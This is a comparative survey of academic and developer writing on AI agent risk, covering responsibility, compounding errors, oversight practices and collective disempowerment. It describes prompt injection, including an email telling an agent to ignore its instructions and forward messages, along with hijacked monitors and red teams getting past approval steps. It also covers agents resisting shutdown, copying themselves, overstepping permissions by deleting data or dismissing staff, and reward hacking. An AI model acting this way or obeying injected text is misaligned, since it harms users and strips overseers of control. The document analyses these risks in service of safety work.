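# Academic and civil-society accounts of AI agent risk compared with developers' own

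## Agents, the two kinds of document and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company database, with limited supervision from the person who set the goal. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot. Since 2023 the companies that build agents, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have published guidance on making and using them safely. Over the same period academics, civil-society groups and researchers at other firms have published their own accounts of the risks. The two bodies of writing overlap a good deal but differ in emphasis. The differences matter most on who is accountable for the harm an agent causes and how much control people keep.

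### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives an everyday example. An employee returns from a business trip with photos of receipts and asks an agent to submit them. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, pick out the amount and vendor, choose a category, and enter the claim in the company's system. It then works through these steps in order and observes the results. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and nobody has told the agent what the cap is, it adjusts by pausing to ask whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again. If the employee agrees, the agent adds the policy to its plan and repeats the loop until the claims are in or something else needs a human decision.

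A chatbot could have explained how to fill in an expense claim, but the employee would still have had to file it.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar contrast using a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and takes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and it takes over both the labour and the choice of papers. The researcher does not have to specify which papers are relevant and, the paper adds, may not be able to.

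There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found people in AI applying the word to everything from one-step systems that answer a prompt to customer-support systems that take many steps. The four authors, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for public use, define an agent as software that can make context-specific plans in unpredictable environments. OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree, as do Chan and colleagues, who list four characteristics that tend to increase it.

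That is mostly common ground, but the phrase "fully autonomous" can mislead. Shavit and colleagues use it for systems that set their own goals, which they largely leave out of their discussion. Mitchell and colleagues use it for systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. A coding agent that never departs from its user's goal could therefore be fully autonomous in the Hugging Face sense but not in OpenAI's. A reader who missed this difference could think that OpenAI had left out the systems that Mitchell and colleagues object to.

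### Who stands behind an agent

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product on top of it, including writing its standing instructions and connecting its tools. The user starts the agent and gives it its task. These roles can overlap. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the model developer because it made the underlying model, GPT-4. It also runs some of the infrastructure, so it shares the role of deployer with the firm that built the app. The customer who wants meetings arranged is the user.

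The roles start to matter when something goes wrong. In an example from the same paper, a user outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Each party can blame the others, because the model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have blocked any action without explicit approval, the user could have chosen not to delegate purchasing, and even the airline could have required a human's consent.

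Anthropic instead divides an agent into four components: the model, the "harness" (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment the agent runs in, including the files and systems it can reach there. A well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or a tool with too much access. Training determines only the model. The other components depend on choices that deployers and users make, which is one reason it is easy to shift blame.

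### Misuse, error, misalignment and prompt injection

Misuse is harm that a person intends, as when a criminal runs an agent to defraud strangers. Error is harm from a mistake. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "organize my files", after which the agent deletes what it classes as duplicates and rebuilds the whole folder structure. Misalignment is harm from a system pursuing aims that its users or developers did not intend. Chan and colleagues cite a harmless laboratory example in which a system trained to maximise its score in a racing video game learned to turn in circles forever, which earned a high score without finishing the course.

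An agent's errors and misalignment can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If an agent deletes a user's files, the user sees the same empty folder whether the agent mistook them for duplicates or was pursuing some other aim. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to evaluate malign and benign causes at once.

OpenAI's authors divide the risks differently, into failures, vulnerabilities and abuses. They use "abuse" to mean misuse, and "failure" to cover both error and misalignment. They also use the term "user-alignment" for a system's tendency to follow the goals that its user specifies. This notion is narrow, because an agent that faithfully carries out a swindler's instructions still has high user-alignment.

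A "vulnerability", in the same scheme, is an opening through which an attacker can take over or undermine an agent. Both Anthropic documents discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent treats them as orders. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching a user's inbox finds an email telling it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and a vulnerable model might comply. The attack requires no password and no ill intent from the developer, deployer or user. The same text could spoil a chatbot's answer, but a chatbot without access to email could not forward anything. An attacker has more ways in when an agent reads more sources, and can do more once inside if the agent has more tools.

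### The documents, 2023 to 2026

Chan and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint in February 2023 and presented it that June in Chicago, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The group had 22 members, nearly all at Canadian universities or at Cambridge. They were arguing with other scholars, as OpenAI's white paper did not yet exist. Johnson and Verdicchio had written in 2017 that designers control how their computational artefacts behave, and Wieringa, in a 2020 review of work on algorithmic accountability, had described algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". Chan and colleagues answered that such descriptions leave out how machine-learning systems respond and interact, often with results that nobody foresaw. They distinguished such results from bugs. They also insisted that calling a system agentic does not reduce the responsibility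 of the humans behind it.

In OpenAI's white paper, published ten months after the preprint, Shavit and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues when they adopt the term "agentic AI systems". They also thank several outside academics for comments, including the philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Chan and colleagues had thanked too. Chan and colleagues had already cited proposals by Shavit and by Miles Brundage, another lead author of the white paper, for tracking the use of computing power. On its web page for *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, OpenAI also offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research into the impacts of agentic systems and ways to make them safe. A month later, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) cited both the preprint and the white paper in its definition of agents.

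Mitchell and colleagues followed with the Hugging Face paper in February 2025 and revised it that October. They collected statements about what agents are and what good or harm they might do from product pages, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research. They sorted these by the human values at stake and asked how greater autonomy affects each value. They cite Chan and colleagues on the need to anticipate harm, quote a definition from Anthropic, and cite OpenAI as believing in the benefits of artificial general intelligence. The first version's reference list does not include OpenAI's white paper on agents. They object much more to how the industry describes and sells agents than to what developers had written about safety.

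Anthropic published its framework in August 2025, between the two versions of that paper, and a follow-up on 9 April 2026. The framework sets out five principles, and the follow-up shows how the company applies three of them in its products. Neither text mentions Chan and colleagues or Mitchell and colleagues.

The outside papers are therefore "critiques" of the developers' documents partly because a reader compares them. The authors were often not addressing one another, and a gap between two texts may reflect only their different purposes. It would be unfair to fault OpenAI for not answering an argument that Hugging Face researchers made fourteen months later, but we can fairly ask whether it dealt with concerns that Chan and colleagues had already published, because OpenAI's authors had plainly read them.

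The line between inside and outside is also less clear than the labels suggest. The four authors work for Hugging Face, which distributes *smolagents*, a free library for building agents in a few lines of code. Its main feature is an agent that writes its actions as code, and it supports running that code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, an earlier post by the four, adapts their scale of autonomy from the company's introduction to smolagents. The top level of the scale is a system that writes and executes new code. Whether a sandboxed agent reaches that level is debatable, given the words "beyond predefined constraints", but the company still gives away the means to build something close to what the authors oppose. Their account is an outside one because they do not write for OpenAI or Anthropic, the developers whose framing is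 at issue.

### The question

Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, writes in One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* (2026) that for most of the last few years AI sat in a chat window until somebody asked it for something. That is no longer always true, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The documents from 2023 can now be compared with what has happened since. Which risks did developers stress and academic and civil-society groups treat lightly, or the reverse, and does the evidence since then support either side?

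Responsibility is diffused when so many parties contribute to a harm that none is clearly answerable for it. The plane ticket to Japan is a small example, with four parties involved in a single bill. "Loss of human control" is a looser phrase that covers three kinds of loss. People may willingly, and perhaps too readily, hand decisions over to an agent. An agent may exceed the limits people set for it. Or a whole society may cede decisions to machines through many individually reasonable delegations, without anyone deciding that it should. A developer can write carefully about approval buttons but not address the society-wide kind, so the complaint that developers neglected human control means little unless the critic says which kind.

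"Treating lightly" needs the same care because it can refer to different faults. An author may leave a risk out, name it but propose nothing, or propose a remedy that nobody has tried. A company's web post of a few pages will also omit things that a 26-page academic paper has room for, whatever its writers think of them.

Evidence of some harms also appears sooner than evidence of others. The victim of a hijacked inbox or a mistaken purchase soon notices. Systemic harm, which arises from many small actions across society, may appear late and have no single act that caused it. Chan and colleagues point to a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped to push up rents across the United States, though no single price it set need have looked harmful. A few years of incident reports can confirm a warning about prompt injection long before they could confirm one about societies ceding their decisions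 to AI. Any early count of cases will therefore favour the developers' list of worries over the academics', but a lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that the slower harms are not under way.

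## What developers' documents say about agent risk

The agent risks that developers list vary with the audience they wrote for. OpenAI's 2023 white paper was meant to feed a society-wide discussion. Anthropic's framework and its follow-up are short policy posts. Google and Microsoft wrote mainly for the engineers and security teams who defend software against attack. In March 2026 Anthropic also answered questions from a US standards agency, at much greater length than in either post. The same company can therefore cover a narrow range of risks in one document and a broad range in another, so it helps to compare what the companies wrote about each kind of risk.

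### What makes a system riskier

In OpenAI's white paper, Shavit and colleagues divide agenticness into four components. Goal complexity covers how hard the system's goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals it can meet. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more goal complexity than one that only sorts text into those two subjects. Environmental complexity concerns the settings in which the system can succeed, so a program that plays any board game well has more of it than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, and human customer-service staff still did better at this than rule-based automated systems. Independent execution is the extent to which the system reaches its goal without help, as a car does when it drives itself in certain conditions.

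In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) said that the problems grow in proportion to how agentic a system is. Google security engineers Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) similarly write in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that the autonomy and power that make an agent useful also raise its risk.

OpenAI's paper largely leaves out systems that set their own goals, so the agents it discusses get their goals from people. But an agent could still exceed its limits while pursuing a goal set entirely by its user, and so escape the user's control. The paper describes an agent that is allowed to send emails but not to take some other action. The agent emails a person who has no part in the task and persuades them to take the forbidden action instead, perhaps without the user finding out.

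### Errors that add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Shavit and colleagues point out that rare errors in individual actions can compound until failure becomes likely. They give no figures, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that the task fails if any step does. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

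P(success) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Its chance of getting every step right falls below one half at the 69th step. To finish 90% of the 100-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

These figures are too pessimistic for an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes. If it fixed half of them, its effective reliability per step would be 99.5%, and it would finish about 61% of the tasks. However, Díaz and colleagues give a reason not to count on such repairs. Each cycle of planning and acting is another opportunity for flawed logic or malicious data to take over. A wrong assumption from one cycle can shape the next, which makes it harder for the agent to notice the error.

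Compounding errors also make agents hard to test. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers test each part of a job separately. One early customer did this with an agent for troubleshooting cloud-computing problems, writing separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. But three parts that each work 95% of the time would all work only about 86% of the time, if their failures are independent. Shavit and colleagues accept that good results on the parts do not show that the agent can chain them reliably. They knew of few better solutions than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use.

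### OpenAI's seven practices

Shavit explained in his talk how the team arrived at its list. They imagined an agent going wrong and asked what somebody could reasonably have done to prevent it. The answers were meant to be unsurprising:

1. Evaluate suitability for the task. The deployer or user checks that the agent can do the intended job reliably before depending on it.
2. Constrain the agent's actions and require approval. The user approves actions that are too important to get wrong, such as a large irreversible payment, and the deployer blocks some others outright. The deployer can also make the agent stop at intervals until a person reauthorises it.
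3. Set default behaviours. The model developer builds in common-sense assumptions, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money", and has the agent ask when the user's goal is unclear.
4. Make the agent's activity legible. The deployer shows the user the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions, although models do not always rely on the reasoning they write out.
5. Monitor automatically. A second AI system checks the agent's work faster than a person could, but an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the monitor too.
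6. Make agents attributable. In high-stakes dealings, an agent carries an identifier that lets others trace it to an accountable person, which might deter a fraudster.
7. Keep the agent interruptible. The user can turn it off at any time.

Most of these practices take the trained model as given and add tests, permissions, records and ways to shut it down. Shavit and colleagues deliberately did not recommend ways of training capable agents that follow their users' goals, because the methods were changing too fast for anyone to agree on best practice. They also wrote that the science of predicting a model's behaviour from training choices was in its infancy, so a developer could not guarantee to deployers and users how a model would behave. They left open the question of which harms developers can prevent mainly through training.

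They also left cybersecurity out of the seven practices, though they expected that stopping attackers from hijacking an agent would be a significant challenge. They wrote that the practices were insufficient for mitigating the risks of the systems then in use, "let alone mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI". Shavit repeated this in his talk and added existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

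These admissions limit what a critic can fairly conclude from the list. OpenAI presented it as a starting point and followed most of the practices with questions it could not answer. But a reader who adopted all seven practices would have no plan for a hijacked agent, and would have to trust that somebody else was working on the model's aims.

### Turning an agent off

Shavit and colleagues give interruptibility more space than any other practice. They say a user should be able to stop one category of action, for example by withdrawing the agent's access to a bank account, or shut the agent down entirely. But stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and its user shuts it down after it has sent two invitations, two people are expecting a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare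 a fallback in advance, such as a script that would tell those two what had happened. For a complicated task, carrying out the fallback might itself require an agent.

The agent should also be unable to obstruct its own shutdown, which it might do because it is malfunctioning or because staying on helps it achieve its goal. The authors propose that developers or deployers rank shutting down on request above every other goal, except perhaps when the agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. The rule should also cover any sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. In the talk's question session, Shavit called this an engineering problem as well as a thought experiment, and said that "it's weird that nobody's doing it".

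When the user cannot or will not stop an agent that is causing harm, the deployer could stop it or, failing that, the owner of the data centre could. The paper compares an automatic version to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices plunge. For this to work, those companies would need to know roughly which agents they were running, which would pose some risk to their customers' privacy.

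The passage ends with two ways people might lose the ability to turn an agent off. They might come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would cause serious harm, as shutting down the electricity grid would. The agent might also copy its own code to machines that its user cannot reach. To make either less likely, the paper proposes deciding in advance how far developers, deployers and users must answer for harm after they have lost control, which would give them a reason to build stronger controls. It does not estimate how likely either outcome is, and it leaves open how realistic it is that agents would resist shutdown in the near term.

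By 2026 some of this had become practical advice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate jobs. Ending a task may leave another service with a valid access token, and cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. The security team has to do both and then check that the harm has stopped.

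### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic organised its framework around five principles: keeping humans in control, making agents' behaviour transparent, aligning agents with human values and expectations, protecting privacy, and securing agents' interactions. In most of its examples, nobody acts maliciously. An agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions should get approval before cancelling any. An agent told to stop customers leaving may write to the facilities team about office layouts, which will baffle staff unless it explains that sales representatives in a noisy open-plan area lose more customers. An agent that learns of one department's confidential decisions could mention them to another.

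Anthropic then describes, under the heading of alignment, a "more concerning" case in which an agent's pursuit of a goal can "actively work against users' interests". It refers to tests of extreme scenarios but gives no example. Its explanation also nearly repeats an earlier sentence about innocent misunderstandings, in which a system does something that seems reasonable to it but is not what people wanted, so a reader cannot tell how the worrying case differs from the ordinary one. Anthropic is clearer about the remedy. It considers transparency and human control "particularly important" until it can measure an agent's values reliably, which means it is relying on oversight to make up for what it cannot yet verify about the model.

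The April 2026 follow-up opens with only two risks: prompt injection and agents that misread what users want. Anthropic expects both to intensify. The follow-up does not return to the risk of an agent working against its user, though the company calls getting agents to pursue the right goals, in the way users would want, "one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development". Anthropic says it trains Claude in deliberately ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing to ask. The company also shows users a whole plan for approval, because they sometimes tune out repeated requests to approve single steps.

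The company knew more than the post's short list suggests. A month earlier, in a submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that was collecting views on agent security, Anthropic (2026) had described agents that work properly, stay within their permissions and still do harm. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and from a certain person, meaning only the emails that person sent that month. The agent deletes everything from the last month and everything the person ever sent. Another agent, which has no access to email, passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third is barred from the personnel system but works out salaries from budgets and offer letters in shared storage.

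Anthropic called this kind of failure "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions. It complained that NIST's guidance had no category for such failures because it covered only outside attackers and people misusing the system on purpose. In NIST's guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, all seven examples begin with "an attacker". So "misreading intent" in the April post is shorthand for a risk that Anthropic had just described in detail. The submission was also meant to persuade, since Anthropic used it to ask for shared vocabulary and tests and to argue against prescriptive rules, but that does not make its examples less plausible.

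Google uses a more dramatic term for such failures, "rogue actions", but the term does not imply that the agent is rebelling. It covers both an agent under an attacker's control and one that picks the wrong Mike when its user asks it to "email Mike about the project update".

Microsoft's engineers classified misalignment differently, as an effect that may follow from a flaw in the data or the model, or from an attack. Their white paper of April 2025, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 ways in which agents can fail, and misalignment is not among them. This approach suits an engineer who needs to find a cause and fix it, but it works less well when no component is faulty. The list does include some cases of that kind. In one, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and an agent with full access to the personnel system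 dismisses the person without asking. In another, an agent whose job is to add entries to a database runs short of space and deletes all the existing entries to make room.

### Attackers and the limits around an agent

OpenAI has since covered much of what Shavit and colleagues left out about hijacking. Its 2026 guide lists eight classes of attack or failure for companies to test, starting with prompt injection. The others include poisoned memory, compromised suppliers, runaway execution, and tampering with safeguards or audit records.

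The guide assumes that an agent may fail and aims to limit the consequences. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the files it reads contain instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent may try to follow them, but rules outside the agent block the change, and it has permission only to propose a fix, not to deploy one. OpenAI wants such controls to work even when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". These controls are useful because nobody has to establish first whether an attack, an error or a wrong aim caused the attempt.

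Google recommends something similar. It says that an agent's powers must have limits, that every agent must have well-defined human controllers, and that people must be able to observe what it does. The limits are enforced partly by a "policy engine", ordinary software that checks each action before the agent takes it. A company might set the engine to block any purchase over $500 and to ask the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Such rules are predictable, but they don't account for context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be delivering the summary its user wanted, or it may be leaking the document to a thief. Díaz and colleagues therefore add AI models that judge whether an input or plan looks dangerous, though they admit that new attacks can still fool these models. Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework "aspirational" in the abstract on Google's research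 site, so it describes what Google is aiming for and not necessarily what every Google agent does now.

Of the 27 failure modes in Microsoft's taxonomy, 16 come under security and 11 under safety, which for Microsoft covers harm to users or society. These counts roughly indicate where the company's attention went. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the list began with failures in Microsoft's agents found by its red team, the staff who test the company's systems by attacking them. Colleagues from across the company then reviewed the list, and outside practitioners helped refine it in interviews.

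Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) then shifted the focus further towards security. It added seven categories, nearly all concerned with attackers. One covers tools whose descriptions contain hidden instructions, which let a supplier corrupt an agent without malicious code. Another covers on-screen text that is too small for people to read but that an agent will obey. Microsoft's red team also got past human approval steps more consistently than it exploited any other weakness.

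A year of testing deployed systems is better evidence about attacks than the interviews and forecasts Microsoft had partly relied on in 2025. But it doesn't show well how much attacks matter compared with other harms, because people whose job is to break into systems will mostly find ways to break in. They are unlikely to come across a company gradually losing the ability to do its own accounts, which was one of the 11 safety failures on the original list.

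### Harms beyond a single task

Shavit and colleagues end with four "indirect impacts", which arise from the use of many agents and from society's reaction to them.

Developers' documents describe the risk of adoption races. If an agent writes software quickly but occasionally leaves a serious security flaw, a firm that thinks its competitor is using the agent without supervision may feel it has to do the same. Every firm's software could then become vulnerable, even if each firm would have preferred to go slower.

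The next risk in the paper is labour displacement. Agents can adapt to unexpected conditions, so they expose more jobs to automation than earlier software did. The paper predicts some mixture of higher productivity, job losses and less secure work. It leaves open whether agents will favour small firms, which would gain access to scarce expertise, or large firms, which can afford to run more agents. People without digital skills or access to the technology may lose out.

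Agents could also shift the balance between attack and defence. Human defenders can monitor computer networks partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. Defence gets harder if agents automate attacking but not monitoring, and easier if they make monitoring and response cheaper than attacking. The paper does not predict which will happen.

Finally, many agents may fail at once because they share training data, methods or infrastructure. The white paper's example is a lender whose loan-approval chatbot normally fails 1% of the time. With 1,000 applications a day, a few employees could handle the ten failures. If a shared fault stopped every copy of the chatbot, the same employees would face all 1,000 applications. Managers would have had trouble justifying extra staff for an event they had never seen. Over time, people could also lose the skills needed to take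 over.

The paper says that its seven practices would only partly address these four impacts. Its other suggestions are general, such as active policy to share the benefits, investment in defensive technology, and monitoring across the whole population of agents. It covers the impacts in under three pages, compared with about nine for the practices, and lists no open questions about them.

In his talk, Shavit went further than the paper on how a society might lose control. He said that people could slide into catastrophe by delegating more and more to unreliable systems. He cited a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which police forces, government departments and armies automate their work until their leaders find that they have authority only in name. This could happen without any agent escaping or disobeying. Shavit used the scenario to argue that making one company's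 model safe is not enough and that many parties have to follow good practice. The practices he then presented cover how each party should run its own agents, but none addresses when a society should stop delegating.

Bryan and colleagues describe a smaller version, which they call organisational knowledge loss. For example, a company hands its bookkeeping to an agent, the supplier goes out of business, and nobody left at the company knows how to produce the accounts. Fear of this could also keep a customer from switching suppliers.

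The widest list of risks from a developer is in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length research report that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in April 2024. The report is about assistants that plan and carry out actions for their users. It covers safety, malicious use, manipulation, emotional attachment, trust, privacy, misinformation, unequal access, jobs and the environment. One chapter discusses how assistants that serve different people might cooperate or come into conflict, and the report ends with recommendations for developers and policymakers. Google's guidance for securing agents, written by Díaz and colleagues thirteen months later, shows little influence from the report and does not cite it. The guidance's two main risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, correspond roughly to the report's material on safety, misuse and privacy.

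## The 2023 argument for anticipating harms from more agentic systems

Ten months before OpenAI's white paper, Chan and colleagues posted a paper mainly about the society-wide harms that the white paper discusses only in its last few pages. They argue that machine-learning systems are becoming more agentic and that strong incentives will continue this trend, so researchers should work out the likely harms before such systems are widely used.

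### Why look for harms in advance

The authors place their work in a field they call FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Its researchers have documented harms from algorithms in health care, finance and policing, often by auditing systems already in use. Audits have pushed some designers to reduce the harm, but by then the system has already affected people, and many of those it hurts most were badly off to begin with. Many in the field therefore want to anticipate harms and have drawn up lists of the kinds to look for.

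Anticipating harms is hard to do well. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) blames missed harms partly on "failures of imagination" among researchers and practitioners. It also cites Collingridge's principle that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, when a prediction would be most useful. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) advises analysts to start from a particular use of a system, to help them see which communities it will affect. But a novel system may not yet have users or even a prototype. Chan and colleagues start instead from a property that many systems share. This lets them consider products that did not exist in 2023, but it leaves them with less to say about who would be hurt.

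Chan and colleagues' approach also differs from a line of FATE research, described in *AI Mismatches* (2025), on the harm AI causes when it performs its task badly. They agree that hype about AI is a problem, but they think underrating what systems can do is also dangerous, and several of the harms they expect would come from systems that do their job well.

### The four characteristics

Chan and colleagues treat a system as more agentic the more it has of four characteristics, especially in combination:

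- **Underspecification** is how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness** is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

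The paper compares a search engine with a system that compiles a literature review from a topic alone, but it does not go through the characteristics one by one. The biggest difference is in underspecification. The review-writing system also has a more direct impact, since it chooses and reads the papers without human involvement, although a person still decides what to do with the finished document. It has to plan, because what it finds in one bibliography affects what it opens next. The two systems may differ least in goal-directedness, as engineers can also tune a search engine to a numerical measure of relevance.

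The scheme draws heavily on principal-agent theory in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has different information and incentives. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder doesn't explain how to lay bricks and can't watch every brick being laid. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and the algorithmic system as the agent.

They also separate agency from autonomy, which they take to mean working for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but they work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so the authors conclude that these robots have no agency. On this view, we can learn little about risk from how long a machine runs unsupervised unless we also know how much it can decide and how far its effects reach.

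The robot example fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which declines to sort systems into agents and non-agents but says flatly that the robot isn't an agent. A robot that welds car doors with nobody involved would also seem to score high on directness of impact, the characteristic that the paper says corresponds most closely to autonomy. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, avoids the problem by giving each system a profile of seven capacities, including autonomy, planning and learning, all of them matters of degree. Chai and Railton are willing to call a robotic vacuum cleaner a very limited agent, and could presumably say the same of many factory robots.

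### Systemic and delayed harm

Chan and colleagues first discuss harms that are both systemic and delayed. Even a system that makes only low-stakes decisions could do lasting damage of this kind, because its small effects add up.

The paper's example of the rent-setting algorithm comes from a 2022 ProPublica investigation. The Texas company RealPage sold landlords software that suggested a daily price for each empty apartment, based partly on private data about nearby competitors' rents. In one Seattle neighbourhood, ten firms managed 70% of the apartments, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings.

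The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that the algorithms cost renters in buildings that used them an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in 2023. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimated the cost at $53 a month for each of more than 4.2 million apartments. They found that landlords with the software charged more than others in booms but less in busts, so part of its effect was to make rents follow the market more closely. Even so, pricing among landlords who used the same algorithm fitted coordination better than competition, though Calder-Wang and Kim caution that this is not forensic evidence of collusion.

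Remedies for the harm certainly came slowly. Landlords began adopting pricing algorithms around 2005, and renters began filing class-action lawsuits in October 2022. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents. A federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). By October 2026 another federal court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

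The RealPage case is a weaker example of harm from *agency* than it looks, though, because the software only recommended prices. Its directness of impact was nominally low, since apartment managers could reject the recommendations, although former RealPage employees told ProPublica that managers adopted as many as 90% of them. The case suggests that harm can build up across a whole market even when a person can reject each recommendation, which should concern anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. It does not show that more agentic software would make such harm more likely.

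Recommender systems fit the argument better, because they choose what a user sees next without asking anyone. YouTube, Meta and Spotify had already deployed some trained with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If the reward is how much time people spend on the service over several months, the system can increase it by finding videos they like or, without anyone intending it, by shifting their preferences towards whatever keeps them watching.

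However, an incentive to manipulate people is not evidence that a system has done so. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring such effects in real products was still an unsolved problem, and that studies of social media's role in political polarisation and poor mental health had produced mixed results. They recommend caution mainly because the platforms are so large.

### Collective disempowerment

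Chan and colleagues' broadest concern is that communities could lose their capacity to decide together how to govern themselves. They call this collective disempowerment and describe two ways it could happen.

Humans might collectively lose power to these systems. A government could deliberately hand a system control of something important, such as tax policy. Or many separate organisations could each delegate a little more, because delegating saves money and the danger is too small for any one of them to worry about. The paper stresses that this loss of power is not inevitable, since it would result from human decisions.

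But people might find it hard to take the power back. The right objective for a system is difficult to specify, and a system that has learned it in training may still behave quite differently in a new environment. People could also understand each of the system's decisions without understanding its overall plan. Here the paper draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that citizens must be able to know why those in authority decide as they do, because otherwise citizens' consent loses its moral force. A tax system that citizens couldn't understand would fail this test even if its taxes were fair.

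Alternatively, power might concentrate in what Burrell and Fourcade (2021) call the "coding elite", a loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms that much of modern life depends on. Chan and colleagues expect more agentic systems to strengthen this group. Building these systems takes so much computing power and data that large companies have an advantage, and each job that agents take over brings the companies' products into another part of society.

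Breaking up or regulating a few dominant firms could help with concentration, but it wouldn't help much if those firms had also lost control. The two dangers therefore need different remedies, and the paper does not say which danger is more likely.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Nine of the 30 let the user choose between providers, which makes it easier to leave any one of them. The reliance on three model families is some evidence of the industry concentration that Chan and colleagues expected, but it reveals little about whether model developers have gained political power.

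### Harms yet to be identified

Chan and colleagues also expect harms that they cannot name, so they describe two kinds of behaviour that might produce them.

Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an unforeseen and perhaps undesirable way to earn its reward. One system playing a racing game, for example, turned in circles forever. Making a model larger or training it for longer can increase reward hacking abruptly, because a more capable model is better at finding loopholes. The paper raises this concern about finance, health care and law. It adds that designers who know about the problem might still deploy the system if the harm would fall on other people.

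The other is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are useful as steps towards something else. Money and power over other people help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them without being told to. The paper cites an experiment by Perez and colleagues (2022), in which more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues warn against overstating this result, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

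### Proposed remedies

The authors call their discussion of remedies preliminary. They suggest testing systems in small experiments and simulations before release, but warn that finding no harm in a test does not prove a system safe. They would like developers to document what their systems appear to be optimising for. They mention limits on computing power, which could slow the growth of agency but would require tracking that threatens privacy. They also discuss democratic control over training data and an "FDA for algorithms", Tutt's 2017 proposal for a regulator that would vet each system before use, as the FDA does drugs.

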